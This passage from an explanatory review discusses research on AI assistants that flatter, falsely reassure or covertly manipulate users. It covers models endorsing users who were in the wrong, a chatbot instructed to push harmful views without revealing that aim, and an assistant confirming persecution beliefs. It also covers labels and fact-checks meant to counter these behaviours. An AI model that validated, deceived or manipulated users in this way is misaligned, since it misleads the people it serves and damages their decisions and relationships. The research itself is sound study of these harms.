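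Many replies mix judgments with claims that people can check. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case from the research in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and added that people normally expect a public park to have bins. The person who wrote the most popular answer explained that the park had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. Calling the intention commendable is one-sided, and the remark about bins gives the user a poor reason to think the park was at fault.

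Ordinary sycophancy usually isn't deceptive in the sense used here, because it doesn't aim to mislead. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can become sycophantic without being told to mislead anyone. This might still count as deception under the broader definition that El-Sayed and colleagues adopt, which doesn't require intent. The experiments are clearer cases of deception, because researchers told the model to take the user's side whatever she had done. If she was in the wrong, the model was following instructions that would give her a false belief.

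### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three collections of text. The first had 3,027 requests for advice. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts in which the community had judged against the writer. The third had 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

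Human replies to the requests for advice endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper reports that the models' average rate was 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points higher, for a rate of 87%, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. If it instead means a relative increase of 48%, the models' rate was about 58%. The paper's headline finding that models endorsed users 49% more often than people did probably also refers to percentage points.

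Models sided with the writer on 51% of the Reddit posts. The human rate was 0%, but only because the researchers had selected posts that the community condemned. Models endorsed the user on 47% of the statements about harmful actions.

These rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. For the typical model, the calculation included only 885 replies to the 3,027 requests for advice, so most users who ask such questions may get no explicit verdict. But Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of the same research, point out that a reply can reassure users without explicitly endorsing the action. A user who writes "I think X. What should I do?" and gets suggestions that don't question X may conclude that X is fine. They report that the results held when they also counted such implicit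 approval. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current assistants.

### Certainty after a validating reply

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit. They read a single reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the Reddit community that it was wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either validated or disapproved of their behaviour. Afterwards, everyone rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

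The table compares ratings after validation with ratings after disapproval. Each percentage is the difference as a share of the average rating after disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
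| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

These figures imply that people who discussed their own conflict rated themselves, on average, at about 4.2 out of 7 for being in the right after disapproval and 5.2 after validation. Their estimated willingness to repair was about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after validation, so even the validated group leaned slightly towards making amends. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, perhaps because participants knew only what they had just read about them.

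Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the results are harder to interpret. If people who had talked to nobody would have rated themselves at 4.3 for being in the right, nearly all of the one-point difference comes from reassurance. If they would have rated themselves at 5.1, nearly all of it comes from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. Only in the first case did the assistant stop people from questioning something they would otherwise have kept questioning. In the second, the people it reassured merely missed a challenge that might have been useful.

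In an exploratory analysis, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This suggests that an assistant's validation can discourage users from reconsidering by leaving out facts that would prompt them to, even if everything it says is true.

Neither a warm tone nor a label saying that the reply came from an AI changed the effect of sycophantic replies on people's judgments, although people trusted the same reply less when they thought an AI had written it. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often described sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest". They also rated sycophantic replies as better and were about 13% more willing to return to the same source with similar questions. This could make a bad decision harder to revisit, since a user who has second thoughts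 may return to the assistant that reassured her.

### Willingness to repair as a measure of revisiting

People cannot undo a past quarrel, so apologising or trying to make things better is about as close as they can come to revising what they did. In the vignette experiments, participants also wrote a message to the other person. In the messages analysed, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received validation. The messages are better evidence than ratings because participants had to choose their own words, although the conflicts were imagined and the messages would not be sent.

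Willingness to repair is still an imperfect measure of revisiting. Someone who thinks hard about an argument and rightly concludes that she owes no apology would score low. People may also apologise to keep the peace without thinking about the argument at all. The scale's three items measure whether people feel they should apologise, act to improve the situation and change certain aspects of themselves, so a person can agree with all three without doing any of them.

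A lower score isn't always worse, either. The imagined conflicts came with a community verdict against the participant, so validation reassured participants about an act that most people had judged wrong. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly minor ones. Some participants had probably behaved reasonably, and the disapproving chatbot may have misled them.

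As in the judge-advisor studies, the researchers asked everyone to reconsider. The results therefore show how validation affects the conclusion people reach, but not whether it stops them from reconsidering on their own.

### Warning labels on a sycophantic assistant

If reassurance works because people mistake a flattering assistant for a neutral one, a warning should weaken its effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In their study, 2,610 people each discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

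One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI and not human. This banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A third group saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows how the two explicit warnings changed people's answers compared with no label, in standard deviations.

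| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning that also mentions harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The results in the first three rows are statistically significant and those in the last two are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic assistant but don't reliably reduce its influence on them.

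The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and belief in being right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, though only the first was statistically significant. The researchers had also decided in advance to consider a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For belief in being right, the confidence intervals for the two explicit warnings extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so that result is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

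The practical conclusion is better supported. In the earlier live experiment, validation raised people's belief in being right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging from the published confidence interval. Even an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations would remove only about a third of that increase. The results are less clear for willingness to repair, which validation had lowered by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The plain sycophancy warning could have restored more than half of this loss or none of it. Everyone in the warning experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so these comparisons combine results from two separate studies.

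Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why a warning might fail. The labels didn't reduce people's feeling that the chatbot understood and cared about them, and this feeling may be what persuades them. People also tend to think that a bias affects others more than themselves. A simpler reason may be that the warning is too general. A woman who reads that her assistant may agree with her when she is wrong still doesn't know whether she is wrong about this plan. Similarly, the investors who learned of the bank's interest still had to work out which fund was worse.

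### A career trial in which praise had no detectable effect

Flattery accompanied successful persuasion in Jones and colleagues' conversations, but evidence from a longer programme suggests that praise alone may have little effect. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, released in September 2026 for a 2027 conference, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) examined the transcripts of a randomised trial. Young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, either by talking to an agent based on GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in a written journal. In the larger of the trial's two studies, people who talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than those who kept the journal.

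The agent in that study was instructed to avoid being overly agreeable and to challenge participants gently, yet it praised or reassured them in 51.7% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%. More than half of participants received no challenges. About 40% of the praise consisted of brief openers such as "Great", but roughly a third of turns still contained substantial praise. The rate of praise was almost the same whether people were exploring options, describing a problem or changing their plans.

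Some people received praise in 24% of the agent's turns and others in 73%, but this difference didn't predict how they felt that evening or how they ended the programme. People who received more praise reported more career doubt, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how doubtful people had been at the start, because the agent gave slightly more praise to people who sounded unsure.

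Pressing people to decide was the only behaviour associated with a worse outcome. The journal posed each decision once, but the agent usually asked again if someone hesitated. About 15% of the 1,145 answered requests for a decision got a reply that wasn't a decision, such as a wish to combine two options. When the agent repeated the request, people committed 55% of the time, but they worded these commitments less firmly than any others. Participants who received more requests also reported more doubt about their careers at the end, with one standard deviation more requests associated with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt.

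This doesn't prove that the pressure caused the doubt. Indecisive people would attract more repeated requests and might have ended up doubtful anyway, as Nepal and colleagues acknowledge. The finding comes from 107 people and was the only result from 32 tests that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In the smaller study, the result was in the same direction but wasn't significant.

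The trial also treated doubt as a bad outcome because its programme was meant to help people commit to a career. But doubt may lead someone with a poor plan to reconsider it usefully. False reassurance would increase commitment and reduce doubt, which the trial would have counted as success, so finding no harm from praise is weak evidence that reassurance is safe. Praise also didn't detectably make people more committed or less doubtful. This is more informative because it counts against the idea that any kind word from an assistant stops users from revisiting a decision.

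This result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Cheng and colleagues. Their chatbot told people that they were right about a particular dispute, while the career agent mostly praised whatever people had just said. Nepal and colleagues couldn't measure whether the agent endorsed bad ideas, because nobody can objectively score a stranger's career choice. Cheng and colleagues also compared validation with disapproval, and the career agent rarely disapproved of anything. If people reconsider mainly because someone challenges them, the amount of praise they get from an assistant that never challenges them may make little difference.

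In the transcripts, participants revised an earlier position in only 115 of 6,491 turns (1.8%). Most of these revisions did not come right after a request for a decision. The count leaves out cases where someone silently reconsidered a plan and kept it.

### Distorted beliefs and regrets in ordinary use

Experiments with strangers' quarrels and career exercises can't show how often false reassurance happens in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The first two authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two are affiliated with the University of Toronto. The researchers had Claude models classify the conversations so that no person needed to read them.

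The researchers distinguished the potential for harm from evidence that harm had occurred. A conversation had severe potential for "reality distortion" if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion or invented information. It counted as actual distortion only if the user's words showed that she had adopted or strengthened a false belief. A second category covered people who acted against their values after handing a decision to the assistant.

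| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted belief | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs of an actual distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs of an action against the user's own values | 0.018% | 270 |

Sycophantic validation was the most common way the assistant could distort beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. In some conversations, the assistant answered claims of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain". The most frequent subject was what another person thought or felt, which an assistant can't know from hearing only one side. These replies are better examples of unsupported assertion than of one-sided advice.

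Many of these users had raised the question themselves, with messages such as "am I crazy?" or "am I wrong?". Someone who asks this is reconsidering her belief, at least briefly, and confident reassurance can stop her. But people who ask may also want agreement rather than an answer. Sharma and colleagues found that users typically sought validation and built on it, and rarely tested their beliefs against reality.

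Most people with distorted beliefs continued to express them and showed no regret, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. People who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the assistant often regretted it at once, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". This may be because a partner's hurt reply gives immediate feedback, while a false belief about surveillance may never be clearly tested.

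User ratings fit this pattern. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with signs of distorted belief were rated positively more often than average, while those with signs of regretted action were rated positively much less often. A company that relies on satisfaction scores would therefore miss cases of false reassurance, even though it would notice actions that users regretted.

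Sharma and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, because someone who regrets a decision may never return to the conversation to mention it. The coding rules were also strict. A user who wrote "that makes sense" after a false claim wasn't counted as having a distorted belief, and the classifier was supposed to output "unknown" in unclear cases. However, classification errors can also inflate a very low rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for about a fifth of the reported cases of distorted belief.

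A chat log can show what the assistant asserted, whether the user accepted it and whether she returned to it later in the conversation. It can't show what she would have believed after a different reply, and many of these users were already suspicious before the conversation began. It also doesn't record what happens after the conversation ends. A woman who accepts a false answer about her health plan and learns the truth at the pharmacy can leave the same log as one who reads the plan documents that evening and switches plans.

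## What prompts users to look again

Designers can try to prompt users to look again before the assistant answers, during the conversation, just after it makes a claim, or once users learn that it misled them. These prompts should help users reject false statements while still accepting true ones, but poor prompts make users more doubtful of everything.

Suppose 60% of people switch health plans after a false challenge from an assistant and 80% switch after a true one.

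| | Switch after a false challenge | Switch after a true challenge | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Prompt that makes people more doubtful | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Prompt that makes people more discerning | 40% | 80% | 40 points |

A researcher who tested both prompts with only false challenges would find the same 20-point drop and conclude that both worked. But suppose nine in ten of the assistant's challenges are true. For every 100 people it challenges, the prompt that only makes people more doubtful would then keep 2 from giving up a good plan and leave 18 in a bad one. Several of the experiments below used only bad advice, so their results don't show which kind of prompt they tested.

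### Deciding before the advice arrives

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think for themselves before they can accept advice. The woman with the health plan might have to write down her choice before the assistant replies, or wait a while for the reply. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a well-known early test, compared designs in which people decided first, waited for the AI's recommendation or had to ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than with explanations alone. However, they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the designs.

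A required first answer is probably weak protection by itself. Jones and colleagues required one, and in their second experiment about nine in ten participants still gave up an answer they felt unsure about. A first answer gives the woman something to compare with the assistant's claim, but she can't tell from it which is correct. It also does little against false reassurance, because when the assistant agrees with her written choice, she has no disagreement to think about.

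In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true or false and say how sure they were. Participants had to give a first answer to each claim, which they could then submit or revise after asking for advice. They asked for advice in 77.1% of 3,875 trials, so committing to an answer did not stop many of them from seeking another view. Over the whole experiment, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% afterwards.

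Everyone had to answer first, so these figures can't show what effect that requirement had. The option to skip the advice is still useful because it let people leave an answer alone, which they did in almost a quarter of trials. But they had not yet submitted anything, so these were not settled decisions.

### Critiques and questions during the exchange

A critique can appear next to the suggestion it concerns. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) call such critiques "provocations" in *It makes you think*. Their software helps people draw up shortlists, for instance of job applicants to interview. The user states a goal, and the AI system suggests factors for ranking the candidates. In one version, each factor came with a provocation of at most two sentences about its risks, biases or limitations.

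If the woman asked such a system to rank health plans, it might suggest sorting them by premium. The provocation could be that the cheapest plans often have high deductibles and may not cover her medicine. That would give her something specific to check, unlike a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

Drosos and colleagues compared the versions with and without provocations in a study of 24 people and found that provocations can prompt people to think critically, including about their own reasoning. How people experienced the provocations depended on the task's urgency and importance, the user's expertise and sense of responsibility, and whether the provocation suggested something they could do.

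This is encouraging for reflection, but it is hard to say whether people became more discerning, because a shortlist usually has no single correct answer. The system also attached a provocation to every factor, good or bad, so a user who became wary whenever she saw one would distrust all the suggestions equally. To tell good suggestions from bad, she would have to read each provocation and judge whether it mattered for her purpose. A language model also writes the provocations, so a deceptive assistant could use them to cast doubt on sound options.

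Questions can also get people thinking. Drosos and colleagues cite earlier work by Danry and others in which people judged logic better when an AI system framed its explanations as questions. Sabouri and colleagues had less favourable results with questions. They wrote advice in eight styles, including a direct statement of the key fact, a step-by-step explanation and a probing question. For the claim that Phil Knight created the sportswear company ASICS, the question was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?", which helps only someone who knows that Knight co-founded Nike.

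People spent about 18 seconds longer on a claim with the questioning style than with the direct style, but their accuracy did not detectably improve. Their confidence rose, as it did with every style.

Surprisingly, accuracy rose after two of the less honest styles of advice. It rose modestly after advice that the researchers had written to mislead people, and by about 18 percentage points after advice containing deliberate absurdities. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that spotting unreliable advice leads people to scrutinise the claim as well.

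There are simpler explanations. The absurd advice about noble gases described them as "generous" and of high social standing, but it also included the correct facts that they are odourless and react very little, so readers could ignore the nonsense and use the facts. Participants also found out after every claim whether they had been right, and each style had its own animal picture, so they could learn which animal to distrust. Each style also had its own five claims, and differences between the claims could explain some of the differences between styles. The researchers describe the study as exploratory.

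Reflective questions can even be associated with worse answers. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, and judged them again. Lastly, they judged new items without help.

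Accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after the discussions than before them. When participants started with a wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and when they started with a right one, they kept it in 99%. The researchers had removed in advance the items that the chatbot got wrong, so it argued for the correct answers. These results therefore don't show that participants were discerning, since a person who believed everything the chatbot said would have done even better.

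Another language model then classified the chatbot's conversational strategies, and the researchers compared these with accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions, broad questions and questions about confidence were all associated with slightly lower accuracy during assistance, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.20. Playing devil's advocate had a much stronger negative correlation, −0.56, but this is based on only six of the 48 cases in the analysis. The researchers did not assign these strategies, so the chatbot may have asked more questions when people were already struggling.

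Delaying a chatbot's answer, or asking questions that make users doubt it, will probably reduce their accuracy when the chatbot is right, but the same doubt could protect them from a deceptive one. The negative correlations therefore suggest that doubting good advice can reduce accuracy. They don't show that reflection makes people worse at judging news. Guiding questions were associated with better performance on the unassisted items that followed (a correlation of 0.29), though that result was barely significant in an analysis of many strategies and may be a coincidence.

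Despite the improvement from the discussions, four weeks of accurate corrections did not make participants better at spotting fakes themselves. Accuracy on the new, unassisted items at the end of each session was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the decline was on fake items. At the start of each session, before participants had used the chatbot that day, accuracy fell by a smaller and statistically uncertain 6.8 points. Rani and colleagues think people may have come to depend on the chatbot, but the study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so tiredness or boredom could also explain the decline.

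### Labels on manipulative replies

Labels could prompt people to look again at an assistant's motives as well as its claims. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) developed DISARM, an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation, and tested it on 488 adults in the United States.

Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100. Each then picked one of a few topics where their beliefs were weakest, and exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot running on a Google Gemini model. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful view without revealing that aim. For example, it might encourage someone who asked about managing money to take large risks.

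The conversation looked ordinary to 250 people, while the other 238 used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, the DISARM group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag beneath each manipulative reply showed the type of pressure it used (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The researchers had dropped an earlier design with a permanent panel listing every tactic because most people in their preliminary interviews found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

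People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Both groups started below the midpoint, at about 37 and 36. The group without labels ended at roughly 53 and the group with labels at 39, so only the group without labels leaned towards the harmful view, on average, by the end.

This effect is much larger than those researchers found for general labels on sycophantic chatbots or for disclosure of a bank's interest. A DISARM tag marks a particular sentence, so the user doesn't have to find the problem herself. But Smith and colleagues tested the notice, the tags and a summary of the conversation as one package, and the notice alone might have produced much of the effect. Some participants may also have been reluctant to report a change of mind just after being warned that the chatbot was manipulating them.

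It is less certain whether DISARM would change what people do, because the experiment measured beliefs and intentions but not choices. People with DISARM averaged 3.2 out of 7 when asked whether they planned to act on at least some of the advice, compared with 4.2 for people without it. The two groups differed more in how far they trusted the chatbot's intentions (3.5 against 5.0).

It is also unclear how much people reconsidered. The researchers coded all 1,927 messages from the DISARM group. People offered no resistance in 40.5% of them, disputed the substance of what the chatbot said in 28.4%, and confronted it about its motives in 4.6%. They asked for sources or proof in only 21 messages.

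These figures probably understate the resistance that followed the warning, because they include the three or so messages each participant sent before it appeared, some 700 in total. The researchers didn't code the messages of people without DISARM, so we can't tell how much of the resistance the labels produced. People who more often went along with the chatbot moved further towards its view, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

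Smith and colleagues did not test an honest chatbot. People with DISARM rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and the chatbot as less capable. Those ratings were reasonable for this chatbot, but the experiment can't show whether the same people would also have rejected good advice that came with a tag.

Tags could often be wrong outside the laboratory. In the experiment, the chatbot recorded the tactic it planned to use before each reply, and the tags were based on that record. A company that wanted to protect users from someone else's chatbot would have to detect the tactics from the text. When the researchers tried this on 100 replies, their classifier agreed with human annotators at a rate barely above chance, and the two humans agreed with each other only moderately. With so many errors, a detector would tag honest replies and leave manipulative ones untagged. Users might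 then learn to ignore the tags or treat an untagged lie as safe.

### A button for checking the claim

A fact-check has an advantage over a warning because its result depends on whether the claim is true. In *Chat but Verify* (in press, *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*), Liao and Sundar tested fact-checking in an experiment with 477 adults and a health assistant that gave false information. They varied how conversational the assistant was and what participants could do to verify its claims.

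According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the research, participants believed they were testing a new assistant based on ChatGPT, but all saw the same prepared dialogue. The conversational version greeted them, made small talk and remembered details from earlier in the chat. Each false claim stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

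| Group | What participants could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nothing | Comparison group |
| Button that didn't work | See an offer to check the information, but not use it | Trust about the same as with no button |
| Required check | Had to check before going on | People who checked found the information less credible |
| Optional check | Could check or move on | 61 of 122 people checked; those who did found the information less credible |

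People trusted the conversational version more, apparently because they found it less cold and mechanical. They did not think it was more accurate or objective. Checking the information counteracted that trust by making the information less believable.

A visible offer to check might have reassured people or made them suspicious, so a button that nobody can use is a useful comparison. The offer alone had little effect of either kind. The check made a difference only when people carried it out, and Век reports that exactly half of those with a choice did so.

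That rate is high compared with Møller and colleagues' experiment, in which people rarely asked the assistant and then watched the part of the video that held the answer. Pressing a button beside the claim takes less effort than watching a video. But if the people who skip the check would have responded to it like those who use it, an optional button has only half the effect of a compulsory one. Those who skip it may in fact be the most trusting users, and so need it most. The people who chose to check may also have been sceptical already, so the required check is the fairer test of the effect of checking.

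Every claim participants could check in this experiment was false, so lower credibility was always the right response. Liao and Sundar can't tell from these results whether confirming a true claim would restore people's trust, or whether the act of checking would leave some suspicion. I expect accurate checks would make people more discerning, because they would confirm true claims and contradict false ones. The best test would include both kinds of claim and count how often people believed each.

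This study, too, measured trust and credibility rather than a decision. Suppose the woman checks the assistant's claim that her plan covers everything and finds it false. She now has a reason to reconsider her choice, but she still has to compare other plans and fill in the forms.

### After people learn that they were misled

At the end of the DISARM experiment, all participants learned that the researchers had told the chatbot to manipulate them, and what its hidden aim had been. They then rated its advice again. The table shows average ratings out of 7.

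| Rating of the advice | No labels, before and after | DISARM, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.9 → 3.9 | 3.8 → 3.2 |
| Well-rounded | 4.5 → 3.7 | 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Biased | 4.3 → 5.3 | 5.6 → 5.9 |
| Helpful | 4.7 → 4.1 | 3.7 → 3.3 |
| Plan to act on some of it | 4.2 → 3.6 | 3.2 → 2.8 |

Both groups thought worse of the advice once they knew the truth, but neither rejected it completely. People without labels rated the advice more favourably after the full explanation than people with DISARM had before the explanation. Labels during the conversation therefore seem to prevent more of the manipulation's effect than learning about it afterwards undoes. This fits older research summarised by Rani and colleagues, which shows that false claims keep influencing people's reasoning after an explicit retraction.

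A remaining plan to follow the advice is not necessarily a failure, because a manipulative adviser can include some sensible suggestions that a discerning person might keep. Smith and colleagues did not ask people to rate their original belief again after the explanation, so we don't know whether people reversed the changes the chatbot had made to their views.

People also seemed to become more doubtful of AI assistants in general. Their belief that assistants give useful advice fell from 5.3 to 5.0 without labels and from 5.2 to 4.8 with DISARM. Their comfort with acting on AI advice without double-checking fell by 0.3 and 0.4 points respectively. This caution is probably healthy, even if it applies to all assistants, but a lower opinion of their usefulness is harder to justify after one conversation with a chatbot that researchers had set up to mislead. People with DISARM also became less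 likely to think that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind, while people without labels hardly changed their view. All these changes were modest and were measured minutes after the revelation.

Interviews give some idea of what people do over a longer period. For *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had noticed false or misleading answers from ChatGPT, and interviewed 12 of them. The researchers also counted outdated and oversimplified answers as "deceptive", so most of these experiences were closer to honest error than to instructed deception.

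Eight of the 12 interviewees cut back their use of ChatGPT for the task they discussed. One said he had returned to Google after his initial enthusiasm. Three others carried on because they used it for simple tasks in which mistakes were easy to spot. In the survey, 54.1% continued to use ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. Cutting back may have been more common among the interviewees because the interviews covered a particular task, while the survey covered use in general.

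People who use an assistant less for one task are more discerning than those who give it up altogether, but they are still judging a whole category of answers. A person who no longer asks ChatGPT about medicines avoids its false answers on that subject but also loses the true ones. Checking individual claims would avoid this loss, and most interviewees did check when the stakes seemed high. One lecturer started checking only after she first caught an error.

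People found it much harder to check answers on subjects they didn't know. A solicitor who said he examined almost every response in detail also admitted he would accept an answer as true if the topic was unfamiliar. The woman with the health plan could easily do the same when she asks about insurance.

The study also included only people who had noticed a false answer. It examined how they used ChatGPT afterwards, not the decisions they had already made on its advice. Someone who goes back to Google for her next insurance question, for example, may still have the plan ChatGPT recommended.
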